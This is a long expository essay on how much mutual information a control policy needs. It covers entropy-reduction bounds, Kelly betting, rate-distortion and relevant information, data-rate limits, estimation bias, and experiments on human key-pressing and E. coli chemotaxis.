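Comparing a sighted policy with the best blind policy in the same environment would be more natural, but the theorem would then be false. A counterexample is a harsher version of the guessing game, in which a matching entry still produces 00000 but after any other entry the computer outputs one of the other 31 strings at random.

Suppose the computer draws only 10110 and 01001, each half the time. A player who can tell which one it drew has 1 bit of information, matches every time, and reduces the entropy from 1 bit to 0. A blind player can do no better than enter one of the two strings. This matches half the time and otherwise produces a random string, so the outcome has 3.48 bits of entropy, 2.48 more than the state had. One bit of information therefore makes a difference of 3.48 bits. With the same-environment baseline, the supposed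 limit on the informed player's reduction would be −2.48 + 1 = −1.48 bits, but the actual reduction is +1 bit.

The proof fails in this case because seeing the digits changes the distribution that each action faces. Once the player knows the string, every action starts from one possible state instead of two, which is much easier, and B has to cover these easier starting points too. In the harsher game, a blind player who faces a single known string can match it every time and keep the entropy at zero. No blind player can lower the entropy from any start, so B is 0. The limit on the sighted player is then 0 + 1 = 1 bit, and the player reaches it.

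Harsher dynamics can also make the lower bound on information more useful. When all the strings end in 1, the player who sees four digits still removes 4 bits of entropy, but the bound is now the full 4 bits because B is 0.

The 2000 letter defined the baseline only as the largest decrease that open-loop control can achieve, and the 2004 paper added the maximum over starting distributions. Bania restates the theorem without that maximum. This makes no difference when every action just shifts the state by a fixed amount, because B is then zero from every start, but his version is wrong for the harsher game.

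B can be negative when states are continuous. Touchette and Lloyd consider a chaotic system that a controller tries to hold near a target point, using only actions that spread nearby states further apart. If even the gentlest action stretches a small interval of states by a factor of 2^λ on average, a blind controller adds at least λ bits of entropy at each step. A sighted controller needs at least λ bits of information per step to keep the entropy from growing.

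### Information that buys nothing

Because the theorem only sets a limit, a policy can have plenty of information and still not reduce the entropy. Suppose a player sees the whole string and enters its bitwise opposite, so that 10110 becomes 01001. Like the sensor that is always wrong, this policy has full information, here 5 bits. But its entry never matches, so the output is always the secret string and the entropy stays at 5 bits. A player who always enters 11111 without looking does slightly better, because that entry sometimes matches.

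The player with the opposite entries could win every round by flipping each digit. Other policies waste information less obviously. Suppose an aircraft's deviation from its intended height follows a bell curve, and the altimeter has an independent error that follows the same curve. The reading has half a bit of mutual information with the true deviation. If the autopilot corrects by the full reading, it replaces the deviation with the altimeter's error, which is just as large on average, so the entropy doesn't fall. If it corrects by half the reading, the variance of the deviation falls by half and the entropy falls by half a bit, the most the theorem allows. Touchette and Lloyd work out the general case, in which the best correction is the reading multiplied by P/(P + N), where P is the variance of the state and N is the variance of the sensor's error.

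Acting on information can even do harm. Suppose the controller flips a binary digit whenever its sensor reads 1, the digit starts as 0 nine times in ten, and the sensor errs 11 percent of the time. The sensor gives the controller 0.20 bits of information about the digit. After the controller acts, the digit is 1 exactly when the sensor erred, so its entropy is 0.50 bits, compared with 0.47 if the controller had left it alone.

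### Doubling a gambler's money

Few people care about entropy for its own sake, so we might ask whether one bit of information yields at most one bit of anything else. One bit can give a gambler exactly one doubling of capital. *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) describes a gambler who hears the results of baseball games over a noisy private wire while other people still accept bets at the original odds. At fair odds, a winning bet on outcome x returns 1/P(x) dollars for each dollar staked.

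Suppose that after receiving the signal a, the gambler divides all his capital between the possible outcomes in proportion to P(x|a). If the outcome is x, his capital grows by the factor

P(x|a) / P(x)

The base-2 logarithm of this factor is the pointwise information. Over many bets, the number of doublings per bet approaches the average pointwise information, which is the mutual information between the signal and the outcome. If he divides his capital in any other fixed way, the rate is lower by the average relative entropy between P(x|a) and the proportions he uses.

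If the teams are evenly matched and the wire is right 89 times in 100, the gambler bets 89 percent of his capital on the team the wire indicates and 11 percent on the other. Each bet multiplies his capital by 1.78 if the wire is right and by 0.22 if it is wrong. These are the same factors by which a match or a mismatch changed the odds that a policy is sighted. On average, his capital doubles once every two bets, or about 10 times in 20 bets.

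The gambler could raise his expected capital by betting everything on the team that the wire names. After 20 bets, it would be about 100,000 times his original stake, compared with about 13,000 times for the careful division. But he would have a 90 percent chance of being broke by then, and he would be certain to go broke eventually if he kept betting this way. Kelly maximized the average logarithm because logarithms add up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to them. He stressed that this had nothing to do with how much the gambler values money.

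Kelly's result depends on reinvestment. He gives the example of a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not his winnings. This gambler should maximize his expected winnings, so two signals with the same mutual information can have different values to him. With a wire that is right 89 percent of the time, he wins 78 cents a week on average. With a wire that gives the correct result in half of the weeks and sends nothing in the others, he averages only 50 cents. Both wires carry half a bit per game, and either would let a gambler who reinvests double his money every two bets on average.

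If the odds are wrong, the gambler can make money without the wire, but the wire still adds exactly its mutual information to the growth rate, as long as the bookmaker takes no cut. If the bookmaker does take a cut, weak signals may become worthless. For example, if a one-dollar bet on an even game returns $1.90 instead of $2, a tip that is right 51 percent of the time has an expected return of 97 cents, so the gambler should ignore it.

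In a stock market, information usually adds less to an investor's growth rate. *The Efficiency of Investment Information* (Erkip and Cover, 1998) cites Barron and Cover's result that side information raises the growth rate by at most its mutual information with the market. Suppose a stock either doubles or halves each day, with equal probability, and the only alternative is cash. Without information, the best strategy is to keep half the money in the stock, which gives 0.085 doublings a day. An investor who knows each day's result in advance holds the stock on good days and cash on bad ones, and gets 0.5 doublings a day. The information amounts to 1 bit a day but adds only 0.415 doublings, because the investor can't profit from a fall by betting against the stock.

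Erkip and Cover also consider an adviser who has side information but can send the investor only a limited number of bits about it. They show that each additional bit adds no more to the growth rate than the one before, whereas in the guessing game each additional digit added more. The results differ because the adviser can send the most useful information first, while the player has to take the digits in order. For bets on a race, they find that the value of the very first bits, in doublings per bit, is the square of the maximal correlation that Rényi favored. If the adviser's own tip is right 89 percent of the time, this value is 0.78² = 0.61.

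### A password worth a million bits

An online discussion of how much one bit of observation can achieve included an example in which knowing 50 bits lets a sender transmit a million. The channel is locked with a random 50-bit password. The sender submits a guess at the password along with a million-bit message. If the guess is right, the channel outputs the message, and otherwise it outputs only zeros.

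Achievement here means the number of bits of a freely chosen message that the sender can impose on the outcome. If the message is a million bits long, a sender who doesn't know the password has a 1 in 2^50 chance of guessing it, and so gets about a billionth of a bit through on average. A sender who knows the password gets all million bits through. The gain would be even larger with a longer message, so there can be no fixed ratio between bits of knowledge and bits of this kind of control.

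The case doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns the entropy of the outcome. To apply the theorem, suppose a million random bits are stored behind the lock and a correct guess overwrites them with the message. A sender who knows the password can then remove a million bits of entropy. But B is also at least a million bits, because it covers every starting distribution, including those in which the password is always the same and a blind sender happens to use it. The theorem therefore allows a reduction of up to B + 50 bits, a correct bound that doesn't show how much knowing the password helps.

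One objection is that the lock is artificial, since somebody had to build it so that a short password would have such a large effect. The effect does depend partly on the environment, but bank accounts and safes are real and work the same way, so the objection doesn't restore a fixed ratio between knowledge and its effect. Physics does limit the process. Touchette and Lloyd argue in their letter that entropy leaving one part of a closed system has to turn up in another, so the lock can't overwrite a million random bits without adding at least as much entropy to its surroundings.

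### Expected utility

Most theories of choice measure success by expected utility, the probability-weighted average of a number u assigned to each outcome. One can repeat the theorem's proof with this measure, but the result is not about information.

Let the improvement be the average of u(Y) minus the average of u(X), and let B be the largest improvement that a blind policy can achieve from any starting distribution. Given an action a, the improvement is at most B, as before. Averaging over the actions then gives

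average of u(Y) − average of u(X) ≤ B

for every policy, sighted or blind. In the original proof, mutual information entered at the last step, because H(X) exceeds the average of H(X|A = a) by I(X;A). Utility has no such gap. It is linear in the probabilities, so the averages for the separate actions combine into exactly the overall average, and nothing is left over for information to fill.

The bound is correct but uninformative. Suppose the guessing game awards one point if the output is 00000 and zero otherwise, and we score the secret string itself the same way. If the string is always 11111, a blind player who enters 11111 raises the score from 0 to 1. B is therefore one point, which is the most any policy could gain.

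Information helps a policy win points, but a useful bound on how much it helps has to keep the starting distribution fixed. Suppose all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and compare a sighted policy with a blind one that takes each action as often as the sighted one does. Their average payoffs can't differ by more than the total variation distance between P(x,a) and P(x)P(a). By Pinsker's inequality, that distance is at most 0.59 × √I(X;A), with I(X;A) in bits. The best blind policy does at least as well as this one, so that bound also limits the sighted policy's gain over it.

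Because of the square root, small amounts of information can be surprisingly valuable. A policy that matches a fair coin toss 51 times in 100 has only 0.0003 bits of information about the toss, but it gains one percentage point over guessing. At that rate, a whole bit would add about 3,500 points. A policy that always matches has 1 bit and gains only 50 points.

This example conflicts with an assumption in Bania's analysis of expected costs. He proves that a policy's saving over the best blind policy is at most a nondecreasing function of its mutual information, and that this function is zero at zero. The result covers many steps and any starting distribution, but he defines the function as the largest saving available to policies with at most that much information, so the result doesn't give a numerical value for a bit. To show that the saving is at most a constant times the information,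 he also assumes that information grows at least in proportion to a policy's distance from the blind policies. He calls this assumption natural and not very restrictive, but policies that match the coin slightly more often than chance violate it. Halving such a policy's advantage over guessing cuts its information to about a quarter, so no constant works for all of them.

For squared errors, Bania does get a definite number. When an action simply adds to a state that follows a bell curve, as in the aircraft example, I bits of information can reduce the average squared error to no less than

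(lowest average squared error of a blind policy) × 4^(−I)

Each bit of mutual information can at best halve the typical error, so half a bit can at best reduce it to about 71% of its original size. The autopilot that corrects by half the reading has half a bit and achieves exactly this reduction.

### Aiming at a target distribution

Entropy reduction doesn't depend on which outcome a policy brings about, and expected utility doesn't convert to bits at a fixed rate. A goal can instead be stated as a target distribution G(y), the probability that each outcome should have. The target can put all its weight on one outcome or spread it over several, as for a poker player who must mix calls, raises and folds to stay unpredictable.

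A post on a web forum in 2026 proves a version of Touchette and Lloyd's theorem for such goals. For each state, it measures the relative entropy between the target and the distribution of outcomes that the policy produces in that state. The average over states is the policy's loss. If the target is a single outcome, the loss in a given state is log2(1/p), where p is the policy's chance of success, so it is zero for certain success and 1 bit for an even chance. The result compares the policy with a blind copy, which takes each action equally often but ignores the state:

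loss of blind copy − loss of policy ≤ I(X;A) + correction

The correction is at most proportional to the square root of the policy's own loss, so it is zero for a policy that hits the target exactly.

The post has not been peer reviewed, and its author reports significant use of the AI models GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for the proofs. But the case without a correction is easy to check. If a policy hits the target in every state, the loss of its blind copy is the relative entropy between the outcomes of the two policies. Both policies act through the same dynamics, but the original draws its actions from P(a|x) and the copy draws them from P(a). Passing two distributions through the same dynamics can't increase the relative entropy between them, so the copy's loss is at most the average relative entropy between P(a|x) and P(a), which is I(X;A).

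In the post's main example, it rains on half of all days, and somebody has an errand to run. They can take an umbrella, leave it behind or stay at home, and they succeed if they go out with an umbrella in the rain or without one in dry weather. The target is to succeed every day. The best blind policy is to toss a coin between going out with the umbrella and going out without it. This succeeds half of the time in either weather, for a loss of 1 bit. Anyone who succeeds every day has a loss of zero, and must therefore have at least 1 bit of information about the weather.

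Touchette and Lloyd's theorem can't show that this person has any information. If they stay at home every day, the errand always fails, which makes the outcome predictable. A blind policy can therefore remove the entire 1 bit of entropy in the weather, so B is 1 bit and no policy can remove more. The new bound avoids this problem because its target is success, which staying at home never achieves.

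The inequality would be false without the correction. Someone who picks the wrong equipment on 1 day in 100, regardless of the weather, has a loss of 0.014 bits, which is 0.986 bits less than the blind copy's. But their action has only 0.919 bits of mutual information with the weather, so the correction must be at least about 0.07 bits.

With this measure of loss, each bit of knowledge about the password again reduces the loss by one bit. If the goal is to produce a particular message, a sender who doesn't know the password does best by guessing every password equally often. The chance of success is then 1 in 2^50 whatever the password is, which is a loss of 50 bits. A sender who knows the password has a loss of zero, so 50 bits of knowledge reduce the loss by 50 bits. The length of the message doesn't matter, because the loss depends on how improbable success was, not on how much it is worth.

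In the original guessing game, a blind player who aims for the output 00000 has a loss of at least 4.80 bits. A player who always produces 00000 must therefore have at least 4.80 bits of information, whereas Touchette and Lloyd's theorem guarantees only 4. But the new bound gives no useful minimum for the player who enters the first four digits followed by 1. That player never matches a string that ends in 0, and the loss is infinite if a player has no chance of success in even one state where the target requires it. Applied to the same player's results, the older theorem gives a minimum of 1.17 bits.

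## How few bits a task needs, and how many observed policies use

In the guessing game, the player who sees four digits and enters them followed by 1 matches the secret string half the time, with 4 bits of mutual information. Another policy could match it just as often with 1.52 bits. So far we have asked what a policy can achieve with the information it has, but we can also set a required level of success and look for the policy that reaches it with the least information.

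### The least information that will do

Van Dijk and Polani (2011), in *Look-Ahead Relevant Information*, call this minimum the relevant information. If taking action a in state x earns a reward r(x,a), the relevant information for an average reward R is the smallest I(X;A) among all policies that earn at least R on average. It is a property of the task and its environment, and no policy with less information can reach R. Van Dijk and Polani's interest in it comes from biology, where brains and sense organs use a lot of energy, so an animal benefits from taking in only the information its task requires. An animal crossing a forest, for example, has to register where the trees are but not their color.

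As a simple case, let the state be the suit of a playing card, with all four suits equally likely. The action is to name a suit, and a correct answer earns one point, so the average reward is the success rate s. Someone who hears the named suit doesn't know whether it is right, which leaves H(s) bits of uncertainty, where H(s) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability s. If the answer is wrong, there are three other suits to choose from, which leaves at most log2 3 bits more. This limit on the remaining uncertainty is known as Fano's inequality, and it gives

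I(X;A) ≥ 2 − H(s) − (1 − s) log2 3

A policy reaches the minimum if it names all suits equally often and spreads its errors evenly.

| Success rate | Least mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0 |
| 50% | 0.21 |
| 81% | 1.00 |
| 90% | 1.37 |
| 100% | 2 |

The first 0.21 bits raise the success rate from 25 to 50 percent, while the step from 90 to 100 percent takes another 0.63.

Many policies use far more information than the minimum. A player who sees only the color of the card, and always says hearts for red and spades for black, is right half the time, and the answers carry one bit about the suit. Each answer rules out two suits with certainty, which the task doesn't reward. A player who glimpses one card in three and otherwise names a suit at random is also right half the time, since 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/2, yet this player's answers carry only 0.21 bits. The player gets two thirds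 of a bit per card from the glimpses, but the answers carry less because an onlooker can't tell which ones are guesses.

Finding the minimum number of bits is mathematically the same as Shannon's rate-distortion problem, which is to send a message in as few bits as possible when the recipient can tolerate some errors. Here the policy takes the place of the channel, and low reward takes the place of errors, or "distortion."

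The analogy needs care when a policy has to act at once. According to the table, 1 bit is enough for a success rate of 81 percent. But if a sensor sends one binary digit per card and the player must answer immediately, the player can distinguish only two groups of cards and can't be right more than half the time. By Shannon's theorem, one digit per card can bring the success rate as close to 81 percent as one likes, but only if the sender encodes a long run of cards together. The relevant information is therefore the minimum that the actions must reveal about the environment, and a real sensor may have to send more.

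Tishby and Polani, in *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions*, point out that mutual information is a convex function of the policy when the distribution of states is fixed. A policy that tosses a private coin to choose between two others therefore has at most the average of their information, while it earns exactly the average of their rewards. As a result, each additional bit raises the best achievable reward by no more than the bit before it. In the guessing game, the fifth digit added more reward than the first, but a player free to choose any policy would see diminishing returns there too.

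### The form of the cheapest policy

The policies on this curve all have the same form:

P(a|x) = P(a) exp(β r(x,a)) / Z(x)

P(a) is how often the policy takes action a over all states, and Z(x) makes the probabilities in state x add up to 1. The number β sets how much reward counts relative to information. At β = 0 the policy's actions don't depend on the state, and as β grows it gets closer to always taking the best action in each state.

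The formula comes from minimizing I(X;A) − β × (average reward). At the minimum, moving a little probability from one action to another within a state can't lower this quantity. Such a move changes the mutual information in proportion to the difference between the two actions' values of ln [P(a|x)/P(a)], the pointwise information in natural units, and changes the second term in proportion to the difference in β r(x,a). The two changes must cancel, so ln [P(a|x)/P(a)] − β r(x,a) must be the same for every action the policy uses in that state, and rearranging this gives the formula.

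For the playing cards, the correct suit gets a weight of exp(β) and the other three each get a weight of 1, so the success rate is s = exp(β)/(exp(β) + 3). A success rate of 50 percent corresponds to exp(β) = 3, and 90 percent to exp(β) = 27. The success rate rises with information at a slope of 1/β per natural unit. That is 63 percentage points per bit at a success rate of 50 percent, but only 21 at 90 percent.

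The formula doesn't give the policy directly, because P(a) on the right-hand side depends on the policy itself. The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, named after two engineers who published it separately in 1972, gets around this by repetition:

1. Start with any P(a) that gives every action some probability.
2. Use the formula to compute P(a|x) for each state.
3. Average P(a|x) over the states to get a new P(a), and go back to step 2.

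No pass makes the policy worse, and because the problem is convex, the process can't get stuck at a local minimum that isn't global. Running it with many values of β traces out the whole curve.

Suppose a machine sorts parcels into two bins, one for domestic parcels and one for foreign. Three quarters of the parcels are domestic, each parcel in the right bin earns one point, and exp(β) is 9. If we start with both bins equally likely and iterate, the probability of choosing the domestic bin goes from 0.5 to 0.7, 0.767, 0.793 and so on, and settles at 0.8125. The resulting machine correctly sorts 97.5 percent of domestic parcels and 67.5 percent of foreign ones, or 90 percent overall, using 0.34 bits of information. A machine that missorts one parcel in ten of each kind has the same success rate but needs 0.41 bits. The policy that needs the least information for a given success rate favors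 its most frequent action, even in states where that action is wrong.

In tasks with many steps, an action's value includes later rewards, which depend on the policy's later actions. Van Dijk and Polani therefore recalculate future rewards after each pass of the algorithm. They also point out that the original definition of relevant information treats the distribution of states as fixed, usually with all states equally likely, although a policy can influence which states it meets. For example, a traveler might choose a longer but well-trodden path because it has fewer places where a wrong step matters. Their "look-ahead" version adds up the information needed over the rest of the task. They minimize this total with a heuristic, since the exact calculation quickly becomes infeasible in large environments.

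### Keeping an unstable quantity in bounds

Repeated control also requires a minimum number of bits per step, even when the only aim is to keep a deviation from growing without limit. Suppose the deviation doubles at every step unless a controller corrects it, and the controller knows that the deviation lies in an interval 1 centimeter wide. One step later, the interval is 2 centimeters wide, and a correction only shifts it without shrinking it. If the controller learns one bit, whether the deviation is in the left or right half, the width returns to 1 centimeter. With less than one bit per step on average, the width grows without limit.

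This is the simplest case of the data-rate theorem. Stabilizing a deviation that grows by a factor of k each step takes at least log2 k bits per step, so growth of 10 percent takes at least 0.14 bits. If several independent quantities are unstable, their requirements add up, while a quantity that settles by itself needs no information. The result resembles Touchette and Lloyd's for chaotic systems, where a controller needs at least λ bits per step to stop the entropy from growing. Tanaka and colleagues note that control theorists have defined the data rate in several ways, such as by the number of different messages or how often the channel is used, and always found the same minimum for stability.

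Keeping the deviation small takes more than keeping it finite. Tanaka and colleagues look for the smallest directed information from states to actions that achieves a given performance. In a simple version of their problem, the deviation doubles at each step and then receives a random disturbance with variance 1, and corrections cost nothing. Let V be the variance of the deviation just before a measurement, and E the variance that remains afterward. The controller cancels its best estimate, the remaining error doubles, and the disturbance adds to it, so V = 4E + 1. Reducing the variance from V to E takes ½ log2(V/E) bits, which works out as

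bits per step = 1 + ½ log2 [V/(V − 1)]

Keeping the variance at 10 takes 1.08 bits per step, keeping it at 2 takes 1.5, and keeping it at 4/3 takes 2. No amount of information can bring the variance down to 1, because the controller can't predict the next disturbance.

For control problems of this kind, the number of binary digits a sensor has to send is only modestly higher than the directed information. Tanaka and colleagues cite a result that, for a single quantity like this one, a suitable code exceeds the minimum directed information by less than about 1.75 binary digits per step.

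### Estimating bits from a record

To compare a real policy with these minimums, we must estimate its mutual information from a limited number of trials. The obvious method is to count how often each combination of state and action occurs and put the observed frequencies into the formula for I(X;A). This tends to overestimate the mutual information. In the guessing game, a player who tosses a coin for each digit produces each of the 1,024 combinations of string and entry about ten times in 10,000 rounds. The counts vary by chance, which makes the entries appear to depend on the strings. Because mutual information can't be negative, errors in different records don't cancel out.

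When state and action are independent and every combination occurs reasonably often, the expected excess in bits is approximately

(number of states − 1) × (number of actions − 1) / (2 × trials × ln 2)

For the coin-tossing player, this is 31 × 31/13,863 = 0.07 bits. After only 100 rounds, when most combinations haven't occurred, the approximation fails, but a direct calculation shows that the same player would appear to have about 3 bits. For a player who always enters 11111, the estimate is correctly zero after any number of rounds.

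A shuffling test can show whether an estimate is higher than chance alone would produce. We keep the states in their original order, shuffle the actions, and compute the mutual information again. Shuffling preserves how often each state and each action occurs but breaks any connection between them. A thousand shuffles show how often chance gives a value as high as the original. With 32 strings, 32 equally common entries and 10,000 rounds, the shuffled values would cluster around 0.069 bits with a standard deviation of about 0.003. An estimate of 0.08 would be strong evidence that the policy sees the state, but 0.07 would be no evidence.

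Subtracting the average shuffled value does not reliably correct the estimate, because the excess depends on the policy. For a player who copies all five digits, the original estimate averages 4.998 bits, which is already slightly too low, and subtracting 0.07 would make it worse.

The test also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the temperature of a room and the setting of a fan each change once a day, independently of each other, and we record both every minute for ten days. This gives 14,400 pairs of readings, but only ten are independent. The two may agree on most days by luck, and shuffling the minutes would make this look like overwhelming evidence that the fan responds to the temperature. Shuffling whole days instead avoids this mistake.

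Very precise records cause a different problem. If we record a valve's opening to so many decimal places that no value repeats, each value seems to identify the temperature at which it occurred. The estimate then equals the entropy of the recorded temperatures, and shuffling doesn't change it. We have to group the openings into ranges before shuffling can show whether they are related to temperature.

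Large amounts of mutual information are hard to establish from a record alone. David McAllester and Karl Stratos proved that a lower bound that is reliable for every distribution can't grow faster than the logarithm of the number of trials. Suppose a policy copies the state in 1,000 trials, each state is a string of 100 binary digits, and no string appears twice. If all such strings are equally likely, the mutual information is 100 bits. But if the strings come from a fixed list of a million, it is only about 20 bits. A thousand draws from such a list contain no repeats about 61 percent of the time, so we can't rule this out from the record. Excluding every list too short to give 100 bits would take roughly 2^50 trials.

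This difficulty does not arise if the tester draws the strings, because the tester then knows their distribution. If the policy copies a thousand strings in a row correctly, the tester can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below about 0.3 percent. Fano's inequality then implies that the policy has more than 99 bits of mutual information.

### People pressing keys

Psychologists call I(X;A) "policy complexity," and they call giving up reward for a policy with fewer bits "policy compression." Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, tested whether people do this, using 200 participants recruited online. On each trial, a participant saw one of three images and normally had two seconds to press one of three keys. Participants learned from feedback which key was most likely to earn a reward for each image. The study had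 three tasks, each with two conditions.

In the first task, the images came up equally often in one condition, and one image took up 60 percent of the trials in the other. Always pressing the best key takes log2 3 = 1.585 bits in the first condition and 1.371 bits in the second. Participants' mutual information did not differ detectably between the conditions, but they earned more when one image was common. When they pressed a wrong key for a rare image, they tended to press the common image's key. The parcel machine has the same bias. A standard learning model without the factor P(a) predicts no preference between two equally bad keys. Participants did prefer the common image's key, but only slightly, by 0.25 and 0.15 standard deviations for the two rare images.

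The second task shows more clearly how people differ from the optimum. In one condition, each image had its own correct key, so a perfect score required 1.585 bits. In the other, one key earned a reward for every image, although two of the images also had a second correct key. Pressing the shared key every time would have earned every reward, so the relevant information was zero. Participants preferred the shared key and earned more, but their mutual information fell by an average of only a fifth of the standard deviation of the individual changes. They first had to discover that one key worked for all the images, and many evidently kept responding to the images when they didn't need to.

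In the third task, Lai and Gershman cut the time limit from two seconds to one. Information fell by 0.50 standard deviations and reward by 0.49. In all three tasks, people with more complex policies took longer to respond.

These results support the theory's predictions about the direction of people's errors, but not the stronger claim that people get as much reward as their information allows. Lai and Gershman report that most participants fell short of the optimal curve, and suggest that habits such as repeating recent responses are one reason. They also can't tell whether a person's policy complexity reflects a fixed capacity or how much effort the person chose to make.

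Learning also complicates the measurement, because the estimates cover whole blocks of trials, during which people's policies changed. Suppose someone guesses throughout the first half of a block with three equally common images, then makes no mistakes in the second half. The average of the two halves' mutual information is 0.79 bits, but pooling the trials gives only 0.33 bits, the same as for a steady policy that is right two thirds of the time. The bias from small samples is much smaller here, about 0.03 bits with three images, three keys and 90 trials.

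*Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* (Liu and Gershman, 2025) used a harder task with six images and seven keys. Each image had its own correct key, which earned 1 point, and pressing another image's key lost 0.18. The seventh key was safe and always earned 0.2. The 75 participants in the analysis knew the correct keys in advance, and did blocks of 96 trials with time limits of half a second, one second and two seconds. With more time, they used more information, earned more and pressed the safe key less. Response times were about 0.27 seconds longer for each additional bit.

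Most participants came fairly close to the optimal curve, but part of this agreement is built into the method. Liu and Gershman estimated mutual information with a Bayesian method that adds a small imaginary count to each key before computing frequencies. They set the count at 0.01 so that nobody would lie above the curve, since no policy can. The unadjusted frequencies would not put anyone above it either, because a person's observed choices describe a policy that earns what the person earned. The absence of points above the curve is therefore not evidence about human minds.

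Such a small adjustment also leaves most of the upward bias in place. With six images, seven keys and 96 trials, someone who pressed keys at random would appear to use about a quarter of a bit of information. The bias makes people look less efficient than they are, because the estimate includes information they didn't use. But it can't explain the low scores of 13 participants, who earned no more than 0.15 points per trial. Always pressing the safe key would have earned 0.2 with no information. Liu and Gershman think these participants may have had a poor idea of what each key was worth.

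### Bacteria climbing a gradient

To find food, the bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims in a fairly straight line for about a second, tumbles into a random new direction, and swims again. If the concentration of an attractive chemical is rising, it tends to swim longer before tumbling, so it drifts toward the source. *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited* (Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues, 2021) compared the speed of this drift with the information it requires.

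The state here is the relative rate at which the concentration around the cell is changing, and the action is to swim or to tumble. A cell's own movement produces the changes it senses, so even if the cell ignored the chemical, its actions would have mutual information with those changes. Mattingly and colleagues therefore count only the information that flows from the signal to the behavior, which they measure with transfer entropy, a rate version of directed information.

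They used rate-distortion theory to derive the fastest possible drift for a given information rate. As a fraction of swimming speed, it is

drift ≤ F × √[0.693 × I / (12 D)]

where I is the information rate in bits per second, D measures how quickly random jostling turns the cell off course, and F depends on how the cell swims and tumbles. F is 0.53 for a typical cell. Working out before every tumble whether the concentration is rising would take about 1 bit per second. But 0.01 bits per second is enough for a drift of about 6 percent of swimming speed. The square root makes small amounts of information relatively valuable, as it did for the policy that matched a coin toss 51 times in 100.

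Counting states and actions would have been hopeless at such low rates, so Mattingly and colleagues calculated the information from a model of how cells respond. They measured three things:

- the changes in concentration that cells meet, from the tracks of swimming cells;
- the response of an enzyme that passes on the receptors' signal, in 442 immobilized cells exposed to small rises and falls in concentration;
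- the random fluctuations of the same enzyme, in 262 cells at a constant concentration.

If the signal and the noise follow bell curves, these measurements determine the information rate, which came to 0.22 bits per second times the square of the gradient's steepness, measured per millimeter. In a gradient of 0.2 per millimeter, where the concentration rises by about 22 percent per millimeter, a cell gets 0.009 bits per second, or about one bit every two minutes. Separate recordings of swimming cells showed a drift of 0.86 micrometers per second in such a gradient. Over all the gradients tested, cells drifted at 66 ± 5 percent of the highest speed possible with the information in their enzyme.

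This information is what the cell has sensed, and some of it may never reach the motors that make the cell tumble. But the cell's drift speed sets a minimum for how much does. The highest possible speed grows with the square root of the information, so a cell that drifts at 66 percent of that speed must pass on at least 0.66² = 44 percent of the enzyme's information to its motors. These figures depend on the model and assume shallow gradients, and they combine typical values from different cells.

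A cell that uses its information well may still collect very little of what is available. Molecules of the chemical hit a cell's receptors at random times, which limits how accurately any sensor could track the concentration. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2025), in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, found that E. coli falls far short of this limit, although biologists had widely believed that bacteria came close to it. They measured cells at three concentrations of the chemical aspartate and compared the enzyme's information about the current signal with the information in the arriving molecules. In very shallow gradients, the enzyme had at most about 1.4 percent of the available information. The share rose to about 10 percent in the steepest gradient, but only because the information in the molecules levels off there. Most of the loss came from noise inside the cell.

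It isn't settled whether this makes *E. coli* a poor navigator. The commentary *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* (2026) presents the finding as a challenge to the view that bacteria are masters of the task, and notes that in simulations an ideal cell drifts a few times faster than a real one. *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits* (2026) proposes another interpretation of the low efficiency, based on a regime in which drift no longer depends on input noise, so more information about the molecules wouldn't make a cell climb faster. The information rate also doesn't determine a cell's strategy. *A behavior-environment information loop drives sensory navigation* (2026) reports that bacteria can navigate about equally well with different balances between the information flowing from signal to behavior and the information flowing back.

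## Knowing the state and knowing the laws of the environment

In the guessing game, a blind player does best by entering any string except 00000. A player who avoids 00000 on purpose must know that a matching entry produces 00000. But this player enters the same string every round, so I(X;A) is zero, just as it is for a player who enters 11111 without having read the rules. I(X;A) measures what the action reveals about the present state, not the knowledge used to choose the policy.

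Because the rules never vary within the game, we can measure knowledge of them in bits only by treating them as uncertain.

### A prior over environments

Let E be the environment's laws, drawn from a prior distribution over the laws it might have, and let Π be the policy that is optimal under those laws. The information that the policy carries about the laws is

I(E;Π) = H(E) − H(E|Π)

For example, the guessing game could have 32 equally likely versions that differ only in the special string that a matching entry produces. A blind player who knows the version picks one of the 31 other strings at random and always enters it. An onlooker who sees the entry 10110 learns only that 10110 isn't the special string. The onlooker's uncertainty about the version falls from log2 32 = 5 bits to log2 31 = 4.954 bits, so I(E;Π) is 0.046 bits.

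A player who can see the secret string does best by copying it, which produces the special string in every round whatever the version. The copier therefore has 5 bits of information about the state and none about the version, while the careful blind player has 0.046 bits about the version and none about the state.

A policy can also have both kinds of information. Each day, a mouse finds a yellow box and a blue box, and a coin toss decides which is on the left and which is on the right. In half of laboratories the cheese is always in the yellow box, and in the other half it is always in the blue one. Where the cheese is in the yellow box, a mouse that has learned the rule always opens that box. Someone who knows this can tell where the yellow box is from the side the mouse goes to, which is 1 bit a day about the state. Someone who knows only that the mouse always finds the cheese can work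 out the rule from the color of the box it opens, which is 1 bit about the laws. If the yellow box were always on the left, the mouse would go left every day and have no information about the state, but its policy would still carry 1 bit about the rule.

### Why an optimal policy carries n log2 m bits

Harwood and colleagues calculated I(E;Π) for a large class of environments with n states and m actions. At each step, the policy sees the state and takes an action, and the two together determine the probability of each possible next state. These transition probabilities are the laws of the environment. Each state has a reward, and the optimal policy is the one that collects the most reward on average. A policy is deterministic and has no memory, so it is simply a list with one action for each state, and there are m^n such lists. The onlooker knows the rewards but begins with a uniform prior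 over all possible transition probabilities. If at least two states have different rewards, then

I(E;Π) = n log2 m

With 10 states and 4 actions, for example, the optimal policy carries 10 × 2 = 20 bits about the laws.

The proof first shows that every policy is optimal in the same share of environments. It starts with an environment in which one policy is optimal and compares that policy with any other. In each state where the two policies take different actions, the proof swaps the effects of those two actions. The second policy now produces the behavior that the first produced before the swap, so it is optimal in the new environment. Swapping again restores the original, so the environments in which the first policy is optimal pair off with those in which the second is optimal. The swap only exchanges labels, so a uniform prior gives both sets the same probability.

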